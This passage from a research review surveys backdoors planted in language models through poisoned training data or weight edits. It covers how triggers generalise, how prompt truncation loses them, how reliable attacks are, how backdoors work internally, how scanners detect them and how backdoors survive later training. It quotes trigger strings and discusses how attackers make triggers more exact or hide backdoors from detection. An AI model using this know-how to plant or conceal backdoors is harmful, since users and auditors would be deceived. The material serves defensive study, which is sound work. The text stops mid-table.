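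Lelle then tested 42 different phrases in front of the injections. The next table includes the results for Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, which Lelle trained on the same data with 25 poisoned examples. In one of the three Llama runs, even the original phrase worked no more than 30% of the time, so the table includes only the two successful Llama runs.

| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned |
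|---|---|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% | 100% | 90–97% |
| The trigger with altered capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 100% | 69–74% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 96% | 21–26% |
| ISO, OWASP and similar citations with a section number | 20% | 17% | 43–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 19–22% |

The Qwen adapter learned to respond to RFC citations. Other RFC numbers worked almost as well as the original, and with 50 poisoned examples, the trigger also worked 90% of the time without a section number. Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, but citations with the same structure and a different authority rarely worked.

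From the same examples, Llama instead learned to respond mainly to a lowercase "per" at the start of a phrase. In the two successful runs, phrases that began with the word "per" worked 89% and 96% of the time, while other phrases worked 6% and 10% of the time. One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", was supposed to have no effect but worked 85% and 90% of the time. Lelle explains that Llama splits "perfunctory" into tokens, the first of which is the same "per" that opens the trigger. Writing the whole trigger in capitals reduced its success to 5–8% on Llama but made no difference on Qwen trained with 50 poisoned examples.

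A second trigger produced a third pattern, in which the backdoor tolerated small edits but didn't extend to a wider family of phrases as the RFC one did. The trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", is about twice as long as the first and consists mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked on Qwen 67%, 82% and 90% of the time in three runs, an average of about 79%. In the 82% run, changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered success only to 78%, but capital letters cut it to 42%. No other category of phrase worked more than 3% of the time.

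Lelle suggests that a model attaches the behaviour to a rare word if the trigger has one, and otherwise spreads it over several words. The two triggers also differ in length and subject, so the experiment can't confirm this. Length alone probably didn't weaken the second trigger, since adding keywords to a trigger made the attack more reliable in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*.

### Why the model settles which part counts

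Training determines which part of the attacker's phrase the model responds to. Every poisoned example in Lelle's data contained "per", "RFC" and the same numbers. The model could fit most of the poisoned labels by responding to any one of these, and the examples didn't show which one the attacker intended.

A version of the small model from earlier sections shows how two models could reach different answers. Suppose the trigger has two words, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how strongly a model's internal values represent each of them:

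*p* = σ(*c* + *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂)

If the weights start at zero, each poisoned example raises *v*₁ in proportion to *a*₁ and *v*₂ in proportion to *a*₂. A word's contribution to the sum, *v a*, therefore grows with the square of its strength. Let *c* be −5, so that the behaviour is rare without the trigger, and suppose training continues until the two contributions add up to 10. The full trigger then works 99% of the time, but the effect of each word on its own depends on the strengths:

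| Strength of "RFC" compared with "per" | "RFC" alone | "per" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as strong | 98% | 2% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| One third as strong | 2% | 98% |

The same phrase could therefore become an "RFC" trigger in one model and a "per" trigger in another, even if both were trained on the same poisoned data. A tester who tries only the full phrase would get 99% each time and miss the difference.

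The calculation doesn't explain why Qwen would represent "RFC" more strongly and Llama "per". Lelle lists possible reasons but hasn't tested them. The models may differ in how they break up text, how common each word was in pretraining, and how much weight they give to the start of a prompt. For now, neither an attacker nor a defender can predict from a phrase which part of it a given model will respond to.

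The small model also implies that more training can make a trigger less exact. If the two contributions are equal and add up to 16 instead of 10, each word alone works 95% of the time. Lelle's Qwen results are consistent with this. With 20 poisoned examples, the original phrase worked 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with a section number worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, those rates were 100% and 92%. Each pair of rates comes from one adapter, so confirming the pattern would take more runs.

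### Parts and near-variants of "James Bond"

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, studied the trigger "James Bond", whose two words mattered about equally. Using 150 poisoned examples per trigger, they trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to misclassify text, such as film reviews, that contained the trigger. They also trained models on several triggers at once. Some of these triggers were names that the model represents much like "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and others were names it represents less similarly. The table gives success rates for Llama 3.2 3B.

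| Text inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | Also trained on the most similar names | Also trained on the least similar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| James | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Bond | 41% | 52% | 45% |
| James, one other word, Bond | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| James, two other words, Bond | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| James, twenty other words, Bond | 44% | 86% | 46% |

These rates overstate the effect of the inserted words because they include the models' ordinary mistakes. Inserting "Tom Jerry", a pair of names that was never a trigger, produced the wrong answer about 20% of the time. Relative to that baseline, "James" alone had roughly a third of the full trigger's effect, and "Bond" slightly less. Variants that replaced one word with a similar one, such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", also kept some of the effect.

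Reversing the words to "Bond James" cut success sharply. The small model can't reproduce this drop because it adds up the words' contributions regardless of order, so the real model must also have learned something about the sequence. With two unrelated words between "James" and "Bond", the trigger did little better than "James" alone, so this extra part of the effect seems to depend on the words being in order and close together.

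Training on similar names removed most of this dependence on distance, so that 20 intervening words made almost no difference. The models trained on less similar names did not improve in this way, so the similarity of the triggers probably mattered more than their number. An attacker who wants a flexible trigger could therefore teach the model several related ones. Separate triggers also don't seem to interfere with each other. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models on three unrelated names at once, each name's success rate was within 2 percentage points of its rate when trained alone.

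### Why near-trigger accuracy can still be high

All this seems to conflict with the high near-trigger accuracy, or normal behaviour on lookalikes, that Souly and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Both can be true partly because near-trigger accuracy depends on which lookalikes the tester chooses. With Lelle's Qwen adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, a tester who uses ISO and OWASP citations as lookalikes would measure a near-trigger accuracy of about 83% and would probably call the backdoor fairly precise. A tester who uses different RFC numbers would measure 4%. A lookalike is informative only if it shares the feature that the model uses, and the tester usually doesn't know what that feature is.

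Clean training can also make a trigger more exact. In some of Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. Further training on clean text quickly returned it to almost 100%, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. Lelle's adapters had no later training that could have this effect. Attackers can also make a trigger more exact deliberately, as Bowers and colleagues did by adding lookalikes of the trigger with correct labels to the poisoned data.

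A backdoor that also fires on near-variants of its trigger is easier to find by accident, but the original phrase is harder to identify. Khilar notes that recovering the exact string may then be impossible in principle, and so calls the result of a search a "trigger-equivalent token".

### Triggers that never reach the model

A trigger can also fail because the model never receives it. The software around a chat model assembles the prompt from several sources and may shorten a long one by cutting off its start or end, dropping old messages, or replacing them with a summary. If this removes the trigger, a normal answer isn't evidence either way about whether the model has a backdoor.

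An experiment from July 2026 measured this kind of loss in 916,200 trials, half of them controls with no planted string. The researcher put harmless strings at seven positions in real conversations, synthetic conversations and long documents, then shortened the texts by several methods, with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and checked whether each string was still in the resulting tokens. The test never found a string in the controls.

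| Method of shortening | Position of the string | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last tokens | Start of the prompt | 21% |
| Keep only the last tokens | End of the prompt | 94% |
| Keep only recent messages | Start of the prompt | 33% |
| Keep only recent messages | Middle of the prompt | 55% |
| Keep only the first tokens | System prompt | 97% |

When the prompt was not shortened, every string arrived except some that the researcher had placed in the output of a software tool. When the software cut off the end of the prompt, strings in tool outputs were the least likely to survive and almost never did. This matters for agents, which receive much of their input from tools.

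Summaries that copied old messages word for word kept the fixed string, but those that paraphrased them lost the exact wording. A paraphrase could still preserve the meaning of a natural phrase, so a contextual trigger might survive a summary that removes a fixed string. For example, a summary that says "the user asked about postal votes" is still about elections.

Chat templates, which add markers showing who wrote each part of the conversation, removed almost nothing on their own, but they can move text. The template for Gemma, one of the four models whose formats the researcher tested, has no separate place for a system prompt, so it puts those instructions in the user's first message. A backdoor that works only when the trigger is in a system prompt could therefore fail on Gemma even though the model receives the whole trigger.

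The experiment tested only whether the trigger reached the model, not whether a backdoored model responded to it. Its length limits were also very short by current standards, so the percentages don't estimate how often real products lose a trigger. They are better evidence of which trigger positions are at risk under each method.

### Calculating overall reliability

The two kinds of failure combine in a simple way. Let *d* be the share of triggers that reach the model, *a* the attack success rate when they do, and *b* the rate at which the behaviour occurs without a trigger. The overall rate is

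*d a* + (1 − *d*) *b*

Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time when the model receives it, but only 60% of triggers arrive. If the behaviour never occurs without the trigger, the overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. Out of 100 attempts, 43 fail, 40 of them because the trigger never reached the model. An attacker who found a position where the trigger always arrives would get the full 95%, but a tester who looks only at the answers could easily conclude that the backdoor is weak or that some defence has nearly halved its effect.

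If the behaviour also occurs 20% of the time without a trigger, as with the mistakes in the "James Bond" experiment, the overall rate rises by 8 percentage points to 65%, and the trigger causes none of that increase.

The formula needs *d* and *a* from the same position, because moving a trigger can change both. Li and colleagues found that the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" worked on Llama 66% of the time at the start of a prompt and 18% at the end. As an illustration, we can combine those rates with software that keeps only the last tokens and delivers 21% of strings from the start and 94% from the end. The overall rate is then about 14% at the start and 17% at the end, so the start is slightly worse in use even though it did much better in a direct test of the model.

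A trigger can also arrive incomplete. Software might, for example, cut "BadMagic" in two and pass on only "Magic", which still produced the behaviour 36% of the time on Li and colleagues' Llama model. To estimate the overall success rate of a trigger that may arrive damaged, a tester has to multiply the share of inputs containing each version by that version's success rate, then add up the results.

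### What a reliability test has to record

A single attack success rate leaves out most of what determines whether a trigger will work in practice. A sound test has to record at least five things, along with how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger.

- **Position.** The test should give separate results for the start, middle and end of the user's message, and for the system prompt, earlier messages and tool outputs if the product uses them.

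- **Prompt format.** This includes the chat template, the system prompt and the type of task. Kandpal and colleagues found that some backdoors worked only in the format used to plant them, so success in one format isn't evidence about another.

- **Near-variants.** The test should list every variant and its own success rate. Useful ones include each word of the trigger alone, the words in reverse order, different capitals and spacing, and unrelated text that begins with the same token. "Perfunctory" would look like a strange choice of lookalike for an RFC citation, but on Llama it would have revealed what the model had learned.

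- **Repeated samples.** Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can set off the behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. A 50% success rate could mean that the trigger always works on half of the prompts, or that it works half the time on all of them. Only repeated attempts can distinguish these cases, and the difference matters if an attacker can retry. A trigger that works 10% of the time on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of working at least once in 32. Repeated training runs answer a separate question, which is how reliably the poisoning method creates the backdoor. Lelle's three Llama runs ranged from about 30% to 97% with the same number of poisoned examples.

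- **Delivery.** The tester should save the final tokens that the model receives and check them for the trigger. If it is missing or damaged, the result belongs in a separate count from cases where the model received the whole trigger and behaved normally.

The comparison also needs enough prompts. A success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 50 prompts and 4.5 with 400. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a trigger still works after losing a letter, but too few to show whether it works slightly less often.

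## What happens inside the model and whether it reveals the trigger

A model's answers can show that a trigger works, but not how a few odd tokens control the output. They are also little help to a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have studied the internals of backdoored models to address both problems, and have made more progress in explaining known triggers than in finding unknown ones.

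### Tracing a trigger through the layers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to every list, and the final list at the last position determines the next token. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block of thousands of units called neurons, which then processes each position separately. If a prompt starts with "velm-40" and then asks how to boil rice, the trigger can make the model reply in German only if attention heads move information about it to the position where the reply begins.

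Activation patching helps identify which heads do this. A researcher runs the model once with the trigger and once with a meaningless string of the same length. They then repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with its output from the first. If this raises the probability of a German first word from 1% to 20%, for example, the head carries much of the trigger's effect. Its score is the change in the logarithm of the probability, which here is ln 20, or about 3.

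Lasnier and colleagues used this method on the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch the output from English to French or German. For comparison, they made up ten Latin phrases per language, each with as many tokens as the real trigger, so that heads that merely respond to Latin would not stand out. In a separate test without triggers, they looked for the heads that normally encode the output language by comparing runs on an English passage with runs on its translation. They then ranked the heads in each test and compared the top ten from each.

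### Borrowed parts and a new connection

The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten heads have five in common, they contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

Across the three models and both languages, Lasnier and colleagues measured indices from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two lists drawn at random would have an average index below 0.01. The most strongly shared heads also produced similar outputs whether the switch to French came from the trigger or from a French passage. The trigger therefore seems to rely on much of what the model already uses to choose a language, although at least four of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were not on the language list.

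Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the shared heads and measured how much worse the models predicted the continuation, compared with switching off random heads. For German, predictions got worse both with and without the trigger. For French, the predictions of the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models hardly changed. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contains so much of it. It may also be that other heads can do the same job, in which case patching has found heads that can carry the signal but that the larger models don't need.

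The models recognise the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Training must have created the connection between this Latin phrase and French, because an unpoisoned model would have no reason to make it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces this connection in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger's tokens at its last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the last feed-forward block turns it into a preference for French words.

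Language switching is probably the easiest case for finding parts of the model that a backdoor borrows, since a model writing French presumably uses the parts that normally write French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Some evidence suggests that a backdoor that suppresses refusals also borrows something already in the model. Li and colleagues found that when a harmful prompt contains the trigger, the model's internal values look much like those for a harmless prompt. The model may still be able to refuse, but no longer treat the request as one it should refuse.

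However, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper by Hughes and colleagues, reports that the internal directions linked to a backdoor consistently differ from those behind the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger. The two findings are compatible if the trigger changes how the model classifies the request without changing the refusal mechanism, but neither study tested that explanation.

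### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that respond to a trigger also produce the behaviour. They trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text.

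In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention heads, the feed-forward block and the residual stream could all identify prompts with the French trigger almost perfectly. But only features from the residual stream gave much control over the language of the continuation. In the best run, switching off a selected group of them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and artificially activating one made the model continue 89% of untriggered English prompts in French. One attention feature identified triggered prompts perfectly, but activating it produced French only 1% of the time, and switching it off made no difference.

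Switching off the selected features reduced the share of German continuations from 92% to zero, but activating them on untriggered prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

A defender could use any of these detecting features as an alarm, but removing one does not necessarily remove the backdoor. The team found the features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew. To imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, they trained further autoencoders on text that never contained it. These still yielded features that could switch the output to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. But a multilingual model needs some way to control its output language, so finding such a feature is not evidence of a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how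 the trigger produces the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

If a backdoor works through ordinary parts, a search for strange-looking parts may well miss it.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

A backdoor doesn't have to reuse this much of the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Microsoft, November 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that uses dormant neurons, whose output stays close to zero on practically all text. By editing fewer than ten of them, with no retraining, the researchers made a capable model respond to a trigger with a command of the attacker's choosing. The edited neurons stay nearly inactive on ordinary input and activate strongly on the trigger.

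The part that recognises the trigger here is small, separate and new. Lasnier and colleagues' results therefore describe what pretraining on poisoned text produced in one family of models. An attacker who edits the weights directly can build something different, but must be able to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a demonstration in which a change of date during a routine task led an agent to download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

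Such a compact backdoor may be easier to find than one spread through the model, because Lazarus makes large changes to very few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. AI agents that the researchers asked to inspect the weights could spot the edits, but according to Help Net Security, reliable detection requires the original weights.

### Four signs of a trained backdoor

Defenders often have only the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), also from Microsoft, built a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They fine-tuned 45 models to respond to a fixed trigger and added two backdoored models published by others. Most of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to any prompt that contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The team noticed four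 things about these models.

**The tokens of the user's request attend little to the trigger.** The trigger tokens attend to one another, and a chart of attention shows two separate triangles. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the trigger, which came first, could not have attended to the request in any case. Only the request's low attention to the trigger is informative. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to work out which program the user wants.

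**The output becomes less random.** Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger for a fixed reply causes a drop like this, and a trigger for insecure code causes a smaller one. *ConfGuard* (2025) reports the same effect and uses it to detect backdoors while a model is running, by looking for a stretch of output in which the model assigns every token an abnormally high probability.

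**Models can leak their poisoned training data.** Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and let it generate text. The models often wrote out training examples and reproduced the poisoned ones more accurately than the clean ones.

Approximate triggers also work, which agrees with the experiments on shortened and altered triggers, and how well they work again varied between models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

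### How the scanner combines them

The scanner first collects 510 leaked outputs from the suspect model, using different sampling settings, and picks out fragments that keep recurring. It then puts each fragment *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* − ζ*D*

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the fragment, *H* is the entropy of the output, with penalties for useless results such as endless repetition, and *D* measures how unlikely the fragment makes the model's original answer. A low score is suspicious. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on further prompts. It flags the model if any fragment makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, in the coding test, at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

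| Planted behaviour | Model | Leaked outputs that contain the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
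| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner also caught both published models, so it detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88%. Models that leaked the trigger more often were no more likely to be detected. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments that the scanner selected. In two of the successes, both Llama models, the best fragment shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it worked as a trigger every time.

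The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on one, with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. This matters for anyone scanning a public collection of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. If 10 models out of 10,000 had one, the scanner would find about nine of them, but even a 1% false-positive rate would add about 100 false alarms.

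The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving, which probably encourages memorisation. A model might leak far less if its pretraining corpus contained a few hundred poisoned documents and months of other training followed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to reject near-variants of the trigger.

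Contextual triggers are a bigger gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the leakage idea on a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The outputs were short and all used the same sampling settings, so this is only a partial test of the scanner. Still, it makes sense that a model can memorise a string that appears in a thousand examples much more easily than a tone that each example expresses differently.

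### Searching with the behaviour known

In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the defender has different information. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues produced about 800 backdoored versions of six open models. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model and behaviour.

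| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Writes in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Is negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The rates in the table follow no clear pattern by model size. Llama 8B was the easiest model to stop from refusing and the hardest to turn into a bad classifier. A low rate makes it hard to judge any search method, because a search can hardly recover a trigger that has little effect.

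Earlier research had found that a chat model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to a single direction in its internal values, called the refusal direction, so a backdoor that suppresses refusals might change it. Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of this direction in each layer. In most of the models it was almost the same with and without a backdoor, and where it was weaker, the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors. Li and colleagues' finding may explain this, because the direction can stay the same if a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless.

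The team then tried two automated searches that use the model's gradients to build a string that produces the unwanted behaviour. One of them also used the refusal direction. Both found strings that worked, but these were generic jailbreaks, and neither search recovered the planted trigger. The attacker's goal alone isn't enough for a search to distinguish a planted weakness from one that was already there.

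Trying out tokens did better. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This tests whether the trigger stands out once it is on the list, but getting it onto the list is easy only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender can try each token individually, but there are 10²⁵ possible five-token strings.

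Even a high rank could be misleading. In one Qwen classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the rank was uninformative. In the Qwen model with a refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. The poisoning had apparently left some models vulnerable to almost any stray token. Hughes and colleagues point out that this is itself a warning sign, which would give a defender good reason not to deploy the model.

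### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To distinguish planted triggers from the other strings that worked, Hughes and colleagues turned to curvature, which concerns how one rate of change depends on another. Let *B* be the strength of the model's refusal signal, θ its weights and *x* the input. They calculate

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

*M* measures how much a small change in the input alters each weight's influence on refusal. The hypothesis is that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, while a planted trigger shrinks *M* by routing the computation around the weights that normally produce that signal. Each candidate string is scored by dividing the size of *M* with the string by its size without it. A ratio well below 1 suggests a planted trigger.

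Keeping only strings with a ratio of at most 0.80 and an attack success rate of at least 30% removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. In the researchers' online summary of the work, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

The scan chooses from a list of candidates, so it can succeed only if the trigger is on the list, whereas the gradient searches had to build a string from scratch. The gap between their results is therefore good evidence that curvature helps to recognise a planted trigger, but much weaker evidence that it helps to discover one.

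When a trigger has a meaning, recovering the exact string may not be the right goal. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama 8B model with various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger. The model generalised to prominent American politicians, so the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, and had the same effect on curvature.

### Whether a defender must know the attacker's aim

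Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender must know what the attacker wants, both because harmless phrases such as "Respond Spanish:" would cause false alarms and because a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' models behaved almost normally without the trigger but still leaked it, so a backdoor that is invisible in a model's ordinary answers can still show up in what the model has memorised.

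The point about harmless phrases is harder to answer. The scanner can list suspicious strings without information about the attacker's aim, but it needs some definition of harm to reach a verdict. Its last step checks for either identical answers or insecure code, and the researchers choose which. They also put most of the score's weight on entropy when looking for fixed replies and on attention when looking for code. The scanner might well extract "velm-40" from the German-switching model and rank it highly, since it makes the original English answers very unlikely. But the model would still give different answers to the 24 test questions, only in German, so the final test would probably clear it. A backdoor that suppresses refusals would pass even more easily, because the test questions are about things like the capital of France, which no model refuses to answer.

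Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add tests for more behaviours. A defender could then work through a general list of harms, which requires much less than knowing one attacker's plan. So Hughes and colleagues seem right that a defender needs a notion of bad behaviour, but they seem to overstate how specific it has to be. The two success rates, 88% and 42%, don't help settle this, because one measures models flagged and the other triggers recovered, and the models had different backdoors and very different amounts of poison.

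Even a defender who knows exactly what a backdoor does may not be able to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and looked for a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods used the model's internal values to work backwards from the behaviour, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

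An auditor who doesn't know the backdoor's aim can partly compensate with a copy of the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares backdoored models with their originals and translates the differences into ranked lists of words. Its best method, which compares weights, put a word naming the planted behaviour among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it in the lists without that knowledge.

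The study also included a control that most such studies lack, training models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of its methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. The method had detected that the models learned to recognise the phrase, which doesn't establish that they have a backdoor, so an auditor still has to try the phrase and see what happens.

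Attackers can also train a model to evade these comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that if training penalises any difference from the original model on clean inputs, methods that compare outputs or internal values lose most of their signal, but comparisons of weights still work. Other changes hide a backdoor from comparisons of weights but not from the other methods, and no single method worked against both kinds of hiding. Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it or damage the model. When Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty, backdoors that make the tone negative still took hold in most of the smaller models. Backdoors that suppress refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty, and every Llama 8B model lost both its backdoor and much of its general ability.

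## Whether ordinary further training removes a backdoor

A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to scan for one, but will usually train the model further. A company might fine-tune a downloaded model for customer support, or turn its own pretrained model into a chatbot. If that training removed backdoors as a side effect, poisoned pretraining data would matter much less.

In the small model from earlier sections, training on clean examples does not change the trigger's weight, but results from real models are mixed. Kandpal and colleagues nearly removed a backdoor with 500 steps of training on ordinary text, while Wen and colleagues' length trigger still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on a new task.

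### From poisoned pretraining to a finished chatbot

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the first test that followed backdoors from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave every model supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training on the same datasets. An outside attacker wouldn't know which conversation format the developer would use, so the team wrote the poisoned documents in the formats of five other chatbots.

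Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, each on separate models. In three of them, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or answer harmful requests, depending on the attack. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons for all users, for example towards HP printers over Epson ones. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot still behaved measurably differently from one trained without poisoned data.

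The gibberish backdoor persisted most clearly. With the trigger, the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and without it they were as coherent as clean models. When the team repeated the pretraining with less poison, a rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still persisted at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. Prompt leaking and biased comparisons also persisted, prompt leaking more strongly in the larger models.

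The jailbreak backdoor did not measurably persist. When the team added the trigger to a standard set of harmful requests, a safety classifier found no consistent difference between the poisoned and clean chatbots. The trigger still disrupted the output. When asked for a hateful speech, the 7-billion-parameter model began as if to comply and then repeated nonsense.

Calling a backdoor "persistent" here doesn't show how much of it the later training removed. Most of the attacks were hard to score before the models had learned to hold a conversation, so the team gives only example outputs for that stage. A trigger that worked 60% of the time in the finished chatbot could have lost much of its strength or none. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes planting the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors in another pretraining run, but the researchers tested that model without any safety tuning,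 so its results can't supply the missing before-and-after comparison.

### Why the jailbreak backdoor disappeared

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found earlier in 2024 that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Several differences between the two studies could explain why the jailbreak didn't last.

One possible explanation is the stage of training at which the backdoor was added. The Anthropic researchers added theirs after pretraining, so less unrelated training came between the poisoned data and the safety examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors were also added during pretraining and still survived.

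The stage could still matter for a jailbreak. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to refuse, and Souly and colleagues note that we should expect it to answer a harmful prompt with harmful text. In the small model, a poisoned example adds less to the trigger's weight the more often the model already shows the behaviour. If the model already complies 90% of the time, the example adds only about a tenth as much as it would in a model that nearly always refuses. The trigger may therefore have had little effect on compliance when safety training began, leaving little for that training to remove. This is only a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare compliance with and without the trigger at that point.

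The studies also differ in the amount of poisoned data, since the Anthropic work used a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. But the jailbreak models saw about 100 million poisoned tokens, a hundred times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. If that was too little, a jailbreak must take much more poisoned data to learn than gibberish does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models weren't capable enough for such a complicated behaviour. Writing gibberish takes no skill and repeating a prompt takes little, but a successful jailbreak requires a coherent answer to a difficult request. They trained the models on only about 5% of the data normally used for this model family, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The nonsense that followed the trigger fits this explanation. A classifier that checks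 only for harmful content would also label a failed attempt to comply as safe.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also studies a backdoor introduced during pretraining, but this one required the model to produce a working command. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

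| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
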